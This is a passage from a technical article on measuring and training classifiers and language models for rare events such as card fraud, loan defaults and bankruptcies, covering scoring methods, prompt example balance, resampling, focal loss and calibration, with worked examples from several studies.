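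If the company mainly investigates payments that the model flags, the unreported frauds will mostly be ones the model missed. Suppose the model catches 120 of 200 frauds, and 40 of the 80 it misses are never discovered. Measured recall is then 120/160 = 0.75 instead of 0.60. Waiting a few months before using the records as test data helps with late reports but not with frauds that nobody ever reports. To find those, the company would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged payments.

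### Applicants who never got a loan

Lenders have a bigger gap in their data, because an applicant they refuse has no chance to repay or default. The Lending Club records, for example, show repayment only for loans that investors funded. A test on such data measures how well a model ranks applicants whom an earlier process approved. Adjusting the scores for prevalence doesn't solve this, because recall and the false positive rate may also differ for refused applicants.

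Suppose a new model would accept 500 applicants whom the old one refused. At the earlier figures of 100 profit on each good loan and 750 loss on each bad one, the lender would gain 7,500 if 10% of these applicants defaulted and lose 120,000 if 40% did. The test data can't show which default rate is more likely.

Reject inference estimates the missing outcomes from accepted applicants with similar details. It can fail if the lender refused people for reasons not in the data, such as something a loan officer noticed in an interview. The most reliable solution is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It will probably lose money on those loans, but it will learn how often such applicants default.

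## Scoring the answers of a language model

A conventional classifier gives each record a number, and the company chooses a threshold. A language model answers in words, so researchers first have to turn its answer into a label or a score. How they do this can greatly change the measured performance. In one test described below, the same model had an F1 of 0.26 when it answered yes or no and 0.79 when it gave a rating from 1 to 5.

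### From a record to a label

There are four steps, and the rarity of the positive class can affect the result at each of them.

1. **A program writes the record as text.** *V4FinBench* lists a company's fields as names and values, such as "country=0 (Poland)". Tan and colleagues include only the ten fields that a random forest found most useful. The text of a single record gives no hint of how rare fraud or bankruptcy is.
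2. **The prompt asks a question.** V4FinBench asks whether the company will go bankrupt, and Tan and colleagues ask how probable fraud is. Neither prompt states the prevalence, so the model has to rely on its own impression of how common the event is or on any labelled examples in the prompt.
3. **The model answers.** If it writes the more probable word, it says "yes" only when it gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". This amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which is usually too high for rare and costly events.
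4. **A program converts the answer to a label.** The researchers decide which ratings count as a flag and what happens to answers in the wrong format.

Yes-or-no answers give only one point on the ROC plot, so a company that wants fewer alerts has no threshold to raise. It can reword the prompt, but must then test the model again to find out how many alerts the new wording produces.

Software can still report an AUROC for yes-or-no answers by joining the single point to the corners of the plot with straight lines. The area under these lines is (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2, which is the balanced accuracy. It is not comparable with the AUROC of a full ranking. In the running example, Setting B alone would give an AUROC of 0.80, while Settings B and C together give 0.90.

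### Answers that are neither yes nor no

Language models sometimes output a refusal or a request for more information, or reach their length limit before giving a verdict. Suppose a model flags the same 300 payments as Setting B, 120 of them fraudulent. It gives no valid answer for 40 of the 80 frauds it misses, or for 1,000 of the honest payments. Its answers are then invalid for 1% of all payments but 20% of the frauds.

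| Treatment of invalid answers | Recall | Precision | F1 (frauds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the test | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Counted as "no" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Counted as errors | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Counted as "yes" | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Dropping the invalid answers raises recall from 120/200 to 120/160, although the model has caught no more fraud. Counting them as errors turns the 1,000 honest payments into false alarms, which ruins precision. (If the software instead treats "invalid" as a third class, precision for fraud stays at 0.40.)

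V4FinBench drops invalid answers when it scores its language model's yes-or-no labels. This favours a model that fails mostly on difficult records, and two models may be scored on different companies. It is better to score an invalid answer by what would happen in use. In fraud detection, it should count as a "no" if the payment would go through and a "yes" if an analyst would have to review it. Researchers should also report the number of invalid answers for each class, because even when the overall rate is 1%, the rate among frauds can be much higher.

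### Three ways to get a score

The first way uses the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and compute

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "no" has 0.87, the score is 0.03/0.90 = 0.033. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.10, which belongs to other words, so every record gets a score even if the model would have written something else. V4FinBench also scores its language model this way, with a threshold tuned on validation records. The method works best when the model answers immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning has mostly determined the answer by the time it reaches "yes" or "no", so the score is often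 close to 0 or 1.

The other two ways are to ask the model to state a probability or to ask for a rating on a fixed scale.

| Score | Level of detail | Available from closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | nearly continuous | only if the provider reveals them |
| Stated probability | often few distinct values | yes |
| Rating | at most one value per step of the scale | yes |

Anyone can download an open model and read its token probabilities, whereas closed models run only on their developers' servers. Any model can state a probability or rating in its answer, because these are ordinary text.

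However, a stated probability may contain little information. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four small open models for probabilities without giving them any examples. On Polish bankruptcies, with 3.9% positives, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 and AUPRC from 0.041 to 0.060, at best about one and a half times the chance level. The models also predicted which staff of Hong Kong financial firms would let their licences lapse, with 2.1% positives. Two of the four had an AUROC below 0.45 on this task, so reversing their rankings would have improved them.

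On a third task, AUPRC was much higher, between 0.84 and 0.88, but a random ranking would have scored 0.80 because the positive class was repaid loans, which made up 80% of the data.

### What tied ratings do to the curves

A five-point rating allows only four useful thresholds, and all records with the same rating are tied. Suppose a language model rates the 100,000 payments in the running example as follows.

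| Rating | Frauds | Honest payments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 180 |
| 4 | 40 | 1,660 |
| 1 to 3 | 40 | 97,960 |

Flagging only the payments rated 5 gives Setting B, and flagging those rated 4 as well gives Setting C. A team that can review 1,000 payments would open the 300 rated 5 and then have to pick 700 of the 1,700 rated 4 at random. It would find about 16 of the 40 frauds rated 4. A finer score might rank more of those 40 near the top.

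Ties can also distort AUPRC. Scikit-learn processes all tied records together, which gives an average precision of 0.26 here if ratings 1 to 3 count as one group. But a custom script may sort the payments by rating and leave ties in file order. If the file lists frauds first, the 120 frauds rated 5 rank ahead of the 180 legitimate payments also rated 5, and average precision rises to 0.71. Researchers should shuffle the records or use software that handles ties correctly.

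### Open models with and without examples

Tan and colleagues tested six open models on four fraud datasets, first with only the transaction in the prompt and then with 20 similar past transactions and their labels added. The second method, FinFRE-RAG, retrieves past transactions that match on the most important categories, such as card type, and then picks those with the closest numerical values. The table shows the results on ccFraud, where 6% of transactions are fraudulent and flagging every transaction gives an F1 of 0.11.

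| Model | Recall, no examples | Precision, no examples | F1, no examples | F1, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Without examples, Gemma 3-27B must have flagged about 95% of the transactions to get these scores. With examples, its recall was 0.54 and its precision 0.57, so it flagged about 6%, close to the true share of fraud.

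The models flagged nearly everything on some datasets but not on others. Gemma 3-12B caught 97% of the frauds on ccFraud but only 1% on IEEE-CIS, where most of the other models also caught fewer than one in ten. One IEEE-CIS fraud was a $12 card payment with a Gmail address. Without examples, GPT-OSS-20B gave it a score of 2, reasoning that the amount was small and the email provider reputable. With examples, it gave a score of 4 because many similar payments had been fraudulent.

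With retrieved examples, Gemma 3-27B had a higher F1 on ccFraud than a random forest (0.52) or XGBoost (0.48), but a lower one than TabM (0.66), a neural network for tables. Its lead over the first two is less impressive than it looks, because Tan and colleagues trained both with extra weight on frauds, which raises the predicted probabilities of fraud. XGBoost had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.32, so a higher threshold might well have improved its F1.

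It is also unclear how much the language models add to the retrieval. Tan and colleagues found that the Gemma models relied heavily on the share of frauds among the retrieved examples. A program could count those frauds without a language model and use the count as a score from 0 to 20, but the paper doesn't include this baseline.

Tan and colleagues also compared the five-point rating with a yes-or-no answer, using three models on the four datasets. The rating gave a higher F1 and MCC in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest gain was for Gemma 3-12B on Credit Card Fraud, where F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.79, although that test had only about 14 frauds. Both exceptions involved Qwen3-14B, which had a higher F1 with yes-or-no answers on Credit Card Fraud (0.49 against 0.31) and ccFraud (0.50 against 0.48).

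The rating may have helped because the models ranked transactions better, or only because a cut-off at 4 flagged a more suitable number of them. F1 and MCC at one cut-off can't separate these explanations, but comparing the AUROC of the ratings with that of the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" would have.

### Why weighted F1 favours silence

As in the running example, weighted F1 is far higher for a model that flags nothing than for one that flags nearly everything, though both are useless to a fraud team. The next table compares Gemma 3-27B on ccFraud with a model that always answers "no". (The accuracy and weighted F1 of Gemma are calculated from its published scores.)

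| | Fraud F1 | MCC | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3-27B, no examples | 0.12 | 0.05 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B, with examples | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The F1 for legitimate transactions has a weight of 0.94, so the weighted F1 of the model that never flags fraud is 0.8 higher than that of the model that flags too many transactions, and only 0.04 lower than that of the model that detects more than half the frauds.

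This especially distorts comparisons between language models, because their share of "yes" answers varies so much with the model and the prompt. A developer could add a sentence telling Gemma that fraud is very rare. If the model then answered "no" every time, its weighted F1 would rise from about 0.1 to 0.91, even though it had become no better at recognising fraud.

### Claude Sonnet 5 on credit-card defaults

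*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with conventional models on Taiwanese credit-card clients, 22.1% of whom defaulted. Claude's prompt contained 12 labelled clients, 6 of them defaulters, while the random forest was trained on 24,000 clients. For each of 2,000 test clients, Claude gave a yes-or-no label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The two curves use that confidence as the probability of default.

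| | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.473 | 0.525 | 0.498 | 0.719 | 0.481 |
| Claude, eight fields only | 0.543 | 0.515 | 0.529 | 0.723 | 0.470 |
| Random forest | 0.373 | 0.668 | 0.479 | 0.790 | 0.577 |

Claude caught about 209 of the 442 defaulters with 189 false alarms, and the forest caught about 165 with 82. Claude had the higher recall and F1, but the forest ranked clients better. Both can be true because Claude flagged 20% of clients and the forest only 12%.

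The forest's recall is therefore lower mostly because of where its threshold lies. When Datta and Prahallad repeated defaulters in the training data so that the classes were equally common, the forest had a recall of 0.561 and an F1 of 0.537 on a larger test set of 6,000 clients. Its precision works out to about 0.51, so it caught a larger share of defaulters than Claude at nearly the same precision. A well-chosen threshold would probably remove Claude's advantage in recall, but the forest would keep its advantage in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

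Datta and Prahallad also tried to use the forest to improve Claude's predictions. Telling Claude to "act as a trained Random Forest" made no significant difference. Showing Claude only the eight fields most important to the forest raised its recall by 0.071. Adding the forest's own prediction for each client raised Claude's AUROC to 0.782, still slightly below the forest's 0.790, so there is no sign that Claude improved on the forest's ranking.

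The study covers one dataset and one language model, with a single draw of examples for each prompt. Its confidence intervals account for random variation in the choice of test clients, but not in the choice of examples or in Claude's answers. The dataset's 22% prevalence is also far above that of card fraud.

### The balance of examples in the prompt

If a model treats the examples in its prompt as a fair sample, their class shares tell it how common the event is. Six defaulters among 12 clients suggest a prevalence of 50%. A researcher can correct a probability that rests on this assumption by converting it to odds:

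corrected odds = stated odds × (odds in the population / odds among the examples)

Suppose a model is shown equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments and gives a new payment a 90% probability of fraud, or odds of 9 to 1. If the true prevalence is 0.2%, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.002/0.998 = 0.018, a probability of about 1.8%. If a missed fraud loses 300 and a review costs 5, the best threshold is 1.7%, so this payment is barely worth reviewing.

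Random examples have the opposite problem. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random set of 20 payments has a 96% chance of containing no fraud, so the examples would usually all have the answer "not a fraud". In models pretrained for tables, Tanna and colleagues likewise found that a context with 92% repaid loans pulled predictions towards repayment.

Language models don't follow the shares as strictly as the formula assumes. Claude flagged 20% of clients after seeing examples that were half defaulters. Its recall also changed with the choice of examples when the balance stayed the same. Recall fell from 0.473 to 0.348 with six defaulters and six non-defaulters that the random forest had found hardest to tell apart, and to 0.403 with clear-cut examples of both classes. Datta and Prahallad did not test an unbalanced prompt, so their study doesn't show how much the balance changed Claude's answers.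 Researchers should therefore fit any correction on validation records instead of relying on the formula.

### Stronger models in late 2026

Some providers now sell models that return a probability instead of text. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available in October 2026 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Google's Gemini Decision 1 also returns probabilities, according to Levin's *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (2026). With these products, users of closed models can get a score even if they can't see token probabilities. But in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) noticed people using the default threshold of 0.50 without checking that it suits their task.

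The most demanding recent test comes from the card network Visa. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 10,000 card transactions, a tenth of them positive, without labelled examples. Visa keeps the meaning of "positive" confidential. Most of the models rated each transaction from 1 to 1,000, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Newer models generally had a higher AUPRC, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra separated the classes best, with an average score of 0.26 for positives and 0.09 for negatives. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.92 for positives and 0.83 for negatives, so it would have flagged most transactions at a threshold of 0.5.

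Even so, every leading model had a recall of zero at the false positive rate Visa uses in practice, which is also confidential. Visa's production model had a recall of 37.5% at that rate on a larger test set.

Ties may be part of the reason. GPT-6 Astra used only 266 different scores for the 10,000 transactions, Claude Fable 5.1 used 114, and the Decisions API used fewer than 50. A limit of 0.1%, for example, would allow 9 false alarms among the 9,000 negatives. If 10 negatives shared the highest score, no threshold could flag any transaction without exceeding that limit, however many positives had the same score. Dou and colleagues don't report how many transactions were tied at the top, so another possible reason is that the models ranked too many negatives first.

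Dou and colleagues report average scores of 0.06 to 0.11 for the three best models, close to the 10% of positives in the sample. But the researchers set that share when they drew the sample, and positives are extremely rare in the full data. On live payments, which are nearly all negative, GPT-6 Astra's average score would stay near 0.09 and greatly overstate the risk.

A company would therefore have to set the threshold from its own records. OpenAI's guide, which Levin quotes, likewise recommends "labeled examples from your application". For rare events, the company should choose these examples as it would a test set, by keeping every known fraud and reweighting a sample of the honest payments.

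## Training language models when positive cases are rare

Developers can fine-tune a language model on labelled examples, which changes its weights, instead of putting the examples in its prompt. When positives are rare, the model has few to learn from. The usual remedies show it more positives, but they also make its predicted probabilities too high.

### What the model learns first

Each training example is a record written as text, followed by the correct answer, "yes" or "no". Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one record is

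loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 for a fraudulent payment and 0.01 for an honest one.

Suppose the model cannot yet tell payments apart and gives "yes" the same probability q every time. With a prevalence of π, its average loss is

−π × ln(q) − (1 − π) × ln(1 − q)

If a model predicts the same probability of fraud, q, for every case, its expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when q equals the actual fraud rate, π. In the running example, with 0.2% fraud, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.002 cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.014. The model can therefore remove 98% of the loss by learning only the base rate, and learning to recognise fraud can only reduce the remaining 2%.

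Although frauds are rare, each one has a large effect on training. Each record raises or lowers the model's score in proportion to the gap between its label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) and the predicted probability. When the model predicts a 0.2% probability of fraud, the gap is 0.998 for a fraud and 0.002 for a legitimate payment, so one fraud offsets 499 legitimate payments.

But frauds seldom appear. Training programs update the model after each small batch of records, and the chance that a batch of 24 contains at least one fraud is

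1 − 0.998²⁴ = 4.7%

In the other 95% of batches, every record pushes the model towards "no".

The total number of positives also matters, because a model trained repeatedly on the same few dozen frauds can memorise them without learning what distinguishes fraud in general.

### Choosing which version to keep

Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and usually keep the one that scores best on validation records. If they choose by accuracy, they may keep a checkpoint that never answers "yes", because a more useful one scores higher only if more than half of its "yes" answers are correct.

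Choosing a checkpoint by loss can lead to the same mistake. Suppose Setting C flags 2,000 payments, of which 160 are fraudulent. One checkpoint gives every payment a fraud probability of 0.2%. Another gives the flagged payments 50% and the rest 0.1%.

| Checkpoint | Average loss | Can it separate frauds from honest payments? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% for every payment | 0.0144 | no |
| 50% for 2,000 payments, 0.1% for the rest | 0.0176 | yes |
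| The same groups, with probabilities corrected to 8% and 0.04% | 0.0091 | yes |

The useless checkpoint has a lower loss than the useful one because cross-entropy heavily penalises the exaggerated 50% probability. Correcting the probabilities doesn't change how the cases are ranked, but it gives the useful checkpoint a clearly lower loss. Developers should therefore recalibrate checkpoints before comparing their losses, or compare them by AUPRC or by recall at the number of alerts they can review.

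The problem is worse if the loss covers the whole text instead of just the answer. For a record of 200 tokens, the improvement from 0.0144 to 0.0091 lowers the average loss per token by only about 0.00003. Predicting the record's wording slightly better could lower it more.

Studies use different criteria to choose checkpoints and settings. Tan and colleagues picked fine-tuning settings by validation loss. *V4FinBench* chose checkpoints of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, by F1 at the best validation threshold. Golgoon and colleagues chose checkpoints by the value of the resulting decisions.

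### Resampling, class weights and the odds correction

Resampling changes the mix of training records, either by copying positives or by removing negatives. To see what this does to the probabilities, take a group of payments that look identical to the model, with a frauds and b honest payments. The true odds of fraud in the group are a/b. If resampling multiplies the number of frauds by s and the number of honest payments by t, the odds become (s/t) × (a/b). The overall odds of fraud in the training data change by the same factor, s/t, so undoing the change gives

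true odds = model's odds × (odds in the population / odds in the training data)

This correction is the same as the one for a prompt with an unrepresentative mix of examples. With two negatives for each positive, the training odds are 0.5. At a prevalence of 0.17%, as in the Credit Card Fraud data, the population odds are 0.0017, so the correction multiplies the model's odds by 0.0017/0.5, or 0.0034.

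| Score after 2:1 resampling | True probability at 0.17% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 3.0% |
| 0.99 | 25% |
| 0.999 | 77% |

If a company's costs justify reviewing any payment with a fraud probability above 1.7%, it should flag payments that this model scores above 0.83. At the default threshold of 0.5, it would review many payments that aren't worth the cost.

Class weights have the same effect without changing the data. Multiplying the training loss on each fraud case by w makes the model's predicted odds of fraud w times too high. Dividing those odds by w corrects them.

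The methods differ more in practice than in theory. Removing negatives discards information, and copying positives encourages memorisation. With class weights, most batches still contain no fraud, and the rare batch that does produces a very large update. Many training programs cap the size of updates, which can cancel part of the weight.

The correction also assumes that resampling changes only the class shares. SMOTE violates this assumption because it creates artificial frauds that lie between real ones, which changes what a typical fraud looks like. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the formula corrects probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, where they must be recalibrated on held-out records instead.

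### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the influence of records that the model already classifies confidently and correctly:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and γ is usually 2. With γ = 2, a legitimate payment with p = 0.99 keeps 0.01% of its ordinary loss, while a fraudulent one with p = 0.10 keeps 81%.

Focal loss concentrates training on difficult records, but it also moves the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. At 0.2% prevalence, a model that gives every payment the same probability minimises focal loss by predicting about 9% instead of 0.2%. This distortion preserves the order of the probabilities, so a separate recalibration step can in principle remove it.

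Developers often combine focal loss with a class weight, which distorts the probabilities further. If frauds have a weight of 900, a payment whose true fraud probability is 0.01% should score about 8% under ordinary loss and about 29% under focal loss.

### Does rebalancing improve the ranking?

Liu tested these remedies on five public datasets with two kinds of tree model, and the table shows the averages. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of positives, measured across groups of records with similar predicted probabilities.

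| Training | AUROC | AUPRC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.850 | 0.606 | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.861 | 0.609 | 0.058 |
| Copied positives | 0.863 | 0.610 | 0.064 |
| SMOTE | 0.867 | 0.612 | 0.061 |
| Negatives removed | 0.839 | 0.585 | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then recalibrated | 0.848 | 0.593 | 0.021 |

Rebalancing changed the ranking only slightly, and removing negatives made it worse. The last row was recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. This cut the calibration error to a third of SMOTE's but used up 30% of the training records, which probably explains part of the lower AUROC.

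We can learn little about fraud from these averages, because four of the five datasets had between 24% and 35% positives. In the fifth, with 1.4% positives, removing negatives raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the tiny training set of about 50 records, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of that size did equally badly. But balancing that sample also meant removing negatives, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the small training set from that of the false base rate. A model that learned only the base rate of balanced data would predict about 50% for every record and have an error of about 0.49, so the false base rate alone could explain the result.

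Studies that score models at a single threshold report much larger gains. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets. On the two-class tasks, plain XGBoost had an average macro F1 of 0.61, and XGBoost with a weighted loss had 0.73. Resampling methods also averaged 0.61. The paper doesn't mention tuning the thresholds, so the weighted loss may have helped mainly by making the model flag more records.

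Newer versions of SMOTE don't seem to change this much. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes CISO, a version that takes about 39 times as long to run as SMOTE but doesn't significantly improve AUPRC over SMOTE, class weights or copied positives. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) advises against routine rebalancing for medical risk models when doctors need accurate probabilities, because it often harms calibration without improving the ranking.

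### CALM and its fourteen frauds

Feng and colleagues used resampling to train CALM, their 2023 language model for credit and risk. They fine-tuned Llama2-chat on six of their nine datasets and held back the other three to test whether the model generalized to new tasks. In the four most imbalanced training sets, they resampled the positives until there were two negatives for each one. They trained for five passes over the data in batches of 24, so a typical batch contained several positives.

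This prevented batches without frauds, but there were still few distinct frauds to learn from. The Credit Card Fraud training set had 7,974 payments, which would include about 14 frauds at the usual fraud rate. Reaching the 2:1 ratio by copying would take almost 300 copies of each, so CALM would have trained on every fraud about 1,400 times over five passes.

The table compares CALM's MCC with that of the model it started from.

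| Dataset | In CALM's training? | MCC, Llama2-chat | MCC, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card Fraud | yes | no valid answers | 0.151 |
| ccFraud | yes | −0.020 | 0.192 |
| Travel Insurance | yes | 0.010 | 0.076 |
| Taiwan | yes | −0.016 | 0.046 |
| Polish | no | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Porto Seguro | no | −0.009 | −0.013 |

MCC rose on the datasets used in training, although the improvement was small for Taiwan, and the Credit Card Fraud result depends on three fraud cases in the test set. MCC stayed near zero on the two held-back datasets in the table. On the Polish data, CALM answered every question, while Llama2-chat gave no valid answer to half of them. Feng and colleagues see this as some progress, but CALM's answers were hardly better than chance.

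CALM also flagged far too many records, as the odds formula predicts. Its accuracy and MCC on ccFraud imply that it flagged about 54% of transactions and caught about 92% of the frauds. At that dataset's prevalence of 6%, a score of 0.5 after 2:1 resampling means a true probability of only about 11%. A corrected threshold would have reduced the flags, but CALM gave only yes-or-no answers, not scores. Feng and colleagues didn't train a version without resampling, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from resampling rather than from fine-tuning in general.

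### Llama 3 with a few dozen distressed companies

*V4FinBench* fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, without resampling, once for each forecasting task. Each version trained on 16,000 company records in batches of 8, and its score came from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". XGBoost trained on the same records.

The compilers describe the training sample as stratified, which normally means it keeps the original class shares. The table's second column is an estimate based on that assumption.

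| Forecast | Distressed companies in training | AUROC, Llama 3 | AUROC, XGBoost | AUROC, XGBoost on the full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | about 57 | 0.825 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 1 year ahead | about 49 | 0.568 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| 2 years ahead | about 42 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.902 |
| 3 years ahead | about 38 | 0.517 | 0.879 | 0.878 |
| 4 years ahead | about 34 | 0.583 | 0.857 | 0.852 |
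| 5 years ahead | about 31 | 0.553 | 0.811 | 0.837 |

Llama 3 ranked companies only slightly better than chance when forecasting beyond the current year. At most about 3% of its training batches contained a distressed company, but rarity alone can't explain the weak results, because XGBoost did well with the same few positive cases. XGBoost performed almost as well as it did when trained on the full data, except on the five-year forecast.

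The current-year result is more surprising because each record includes all three ratios that define distress. A short program could catch nearly every distressed company by comparing these ratios with fixed limits. The fine-tuned Llama 3 apparently did not learn to find them among up to 131 fields and make the same comparison.

Llama 3 had a slightly higher F1 than XGBoost for forecasts two years ahead, 0.119 compared with 0.113. This is weak evidence that Llama 3 is better, because the compilers chose both models' thresholds on validation records with only about 11 distressed companies. They also raised the share of distressed companies in the test set, so these F1 scores are not comparable with those in the main benchmark.

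Fine-tuned language models have done much better on consumer loans. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?*, a working paper for Chile's financial regulator, Beas and Díaz (2024) tested them on Chilean loans. Their best fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 had AUROCs near 0.80, close to that of the best conventional model. The two studies' data differ too much for the comparison to show how much rarity mattered, but Llama 3 can clearly learn to rank borrowers.

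### Fine-tuning or retrieved examples?

Tan and colleagues had far more positives to train on, with about 20,000 frauds left after they set aside 10,000 IEEE-CIS transactions for validation and testing. They fine-tuned three language models on this data and compared them with the same models using FinFRE-RAG, which adds similar past transactions to the prompt.

| Model, on IEEE-CIS | Precision, retrieval | Precision, fine-tuned | Recall, retrieval | Recall, fine-tuned |
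|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The fine-tuned models had higher precision but much lower recall. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models missed some types of fraud or overfitted to the majority class. But a well-calibrated model would show the same pattern if it flagged only transactions that were more likely than not to be fraudulent, because few transactions meet that threshold when the prevalence of fraud is 3.5%.

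The models with retrieved examples also gave ratings, whereas the fine-tuned ones answered yes or no. Tan and colleagues tested retrieval with yes-or-no answers, which allows a fairer comparison with fine-tuning.

| F1 | Retrieval, rating | Retrieval, yes or no | Fine-tuned, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, IEEE-CIS | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3-12B, IEEE-CIS | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, IEEE-CIS | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
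| Qwen3-14B, ccFraud | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-12B, ccFraud | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ccFraud | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

When both methods gave the same kind of answer, fine-tuning had higher F1 and MCC than retrieval in all six comparisons. Retrieval with ratings beat fine-tuning in four of the six, so retrieval's advantage on IEEE-CIS may come from the rating scale and its cut-off. Applying a tuned threshold to the fine-tuned models' token probabilities would have tested this.

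### Balancing the context of a model for tables

Models such as TabPFN read a set of labelled records, called the context, and use it to classify new ones. V4FinBench limited the context to 10,000 records. For the current-year task, a random context of that size contains only about 36 distressed companies.

The compilers compared three ways of fine-tuning TabPFN and building its context:

- random sampling, with no balancing;
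- random removal of healthy companies, until about 3.3 remain for each distressed one;
- prototype selection, which keeps the same ratio but sorts the healthy companies into clusters and takes the most central company from each.

| Forecast | AUROC, no balancing | AUROC, random removal | AUROC, prototypes | AUROC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 1 year ahead | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.941 |
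| 2 years ahead | 0.861 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.902 |
| 4 years ahead | 0.786 | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.852 |

Balancing improved the ranking here by up to 0.084, for forecasts four years ahead. Most of the gain came from random removal, and the prototypes added at most 0.014, for forecasts five years ahead. Positive-class F1 also rose. For example, it went from 0.064 to 0.108 for forecasts two years ahead, compared with 0.098 for XGBoost.

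Removing negatives helped TabPFN but hurt Liu's tree models, probably because TabPFN's context is limited. A tree model can train on every record, so removing negatives only takes information away. TabPFN's context holds a fixed number of records, so each healthy company removed makes room for a distressed one. For the current-year task, a balanced context could hold nearly all of the roughly 2,150 distressed companies in the training data.

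Tanna and colleagues found a smaller gain on loans, where positives are more common. They averaged results across five tabular models and context sizes of about 1,000 to 50,000 records. On Home Credit, using equal numbers of defaulters and repayers raised the average AUROC from 0.703 to 0.734. On Lending Club, it rose from 0.673 to 0.683. Adding artificial defaulters with SMOTE lowered the average to 0.690 on Home Credit and made no difference on Lending Club.

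The effect on decisions was much larger. With random contexts, the models had an MCC of about zero on Home Credit at the default threshold. With a balanced context of 50,000 records, TabPFN had an MCC of 0.258. Its other scores imply that it flagged about 27% of applicants and caught about two thirds of the defaulters, with a precision of about 20%.

Most of that change is a shift in the threshold. With a balanced context and 8% defaulters in the population, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 8%, so the model flags applicants with above-average risk. Tanna and colleagues present balancing the context as a way to avoid zero recall without tuning a threshold, but it also fixes the threshold at the prevalence, regardless of how much a default costs the lender.

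### Training on the value of decisions

Golgoon and colleagues at U.S. Bank tested several remedies with the same cost-based decision rule. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, from scratch on transactions instead of text. Each token stands for the value of one field, such as an amount range, and the model learns to predict the next token in a customer's payment history. Its score is the probability it assigns to the "fraud" token.

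The data were 24.4 million simulated card payments by 2,000 customers, and the test customers did not appear in training. Only 0.11% of the test payments were fraudulent. The researchers trained the same starting model further with each remedy, using about a million decisions per remedy, and repeated the experiment ten times. The cost-based threshold for blocking a payment was about 5% for the largest payments and 7% for those in the middle of the severity scale.

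Utility in the table is the total value of the decisions per 1,000 payments.

| Model | Utility | AUPRC | Calibration error | Payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0.19 | | | 0% |
| Standard training | 1.17 | 0.690 | 0.0003 | 0.12% |
| Class weights | −0.76 | 0.695 | 0.0126 | 2.4% |
| Focal loss | −28.8 | 0.693 | 0.0948 | 31% |
| Oversampling | 0.06 | 0.724 | 0.0083 | 1.6% |
| Expected utility | 1.26 | 0.738 | 0.0006 | 0.14% |
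| Perfect decisions | 1.58 | | | 0.11% |

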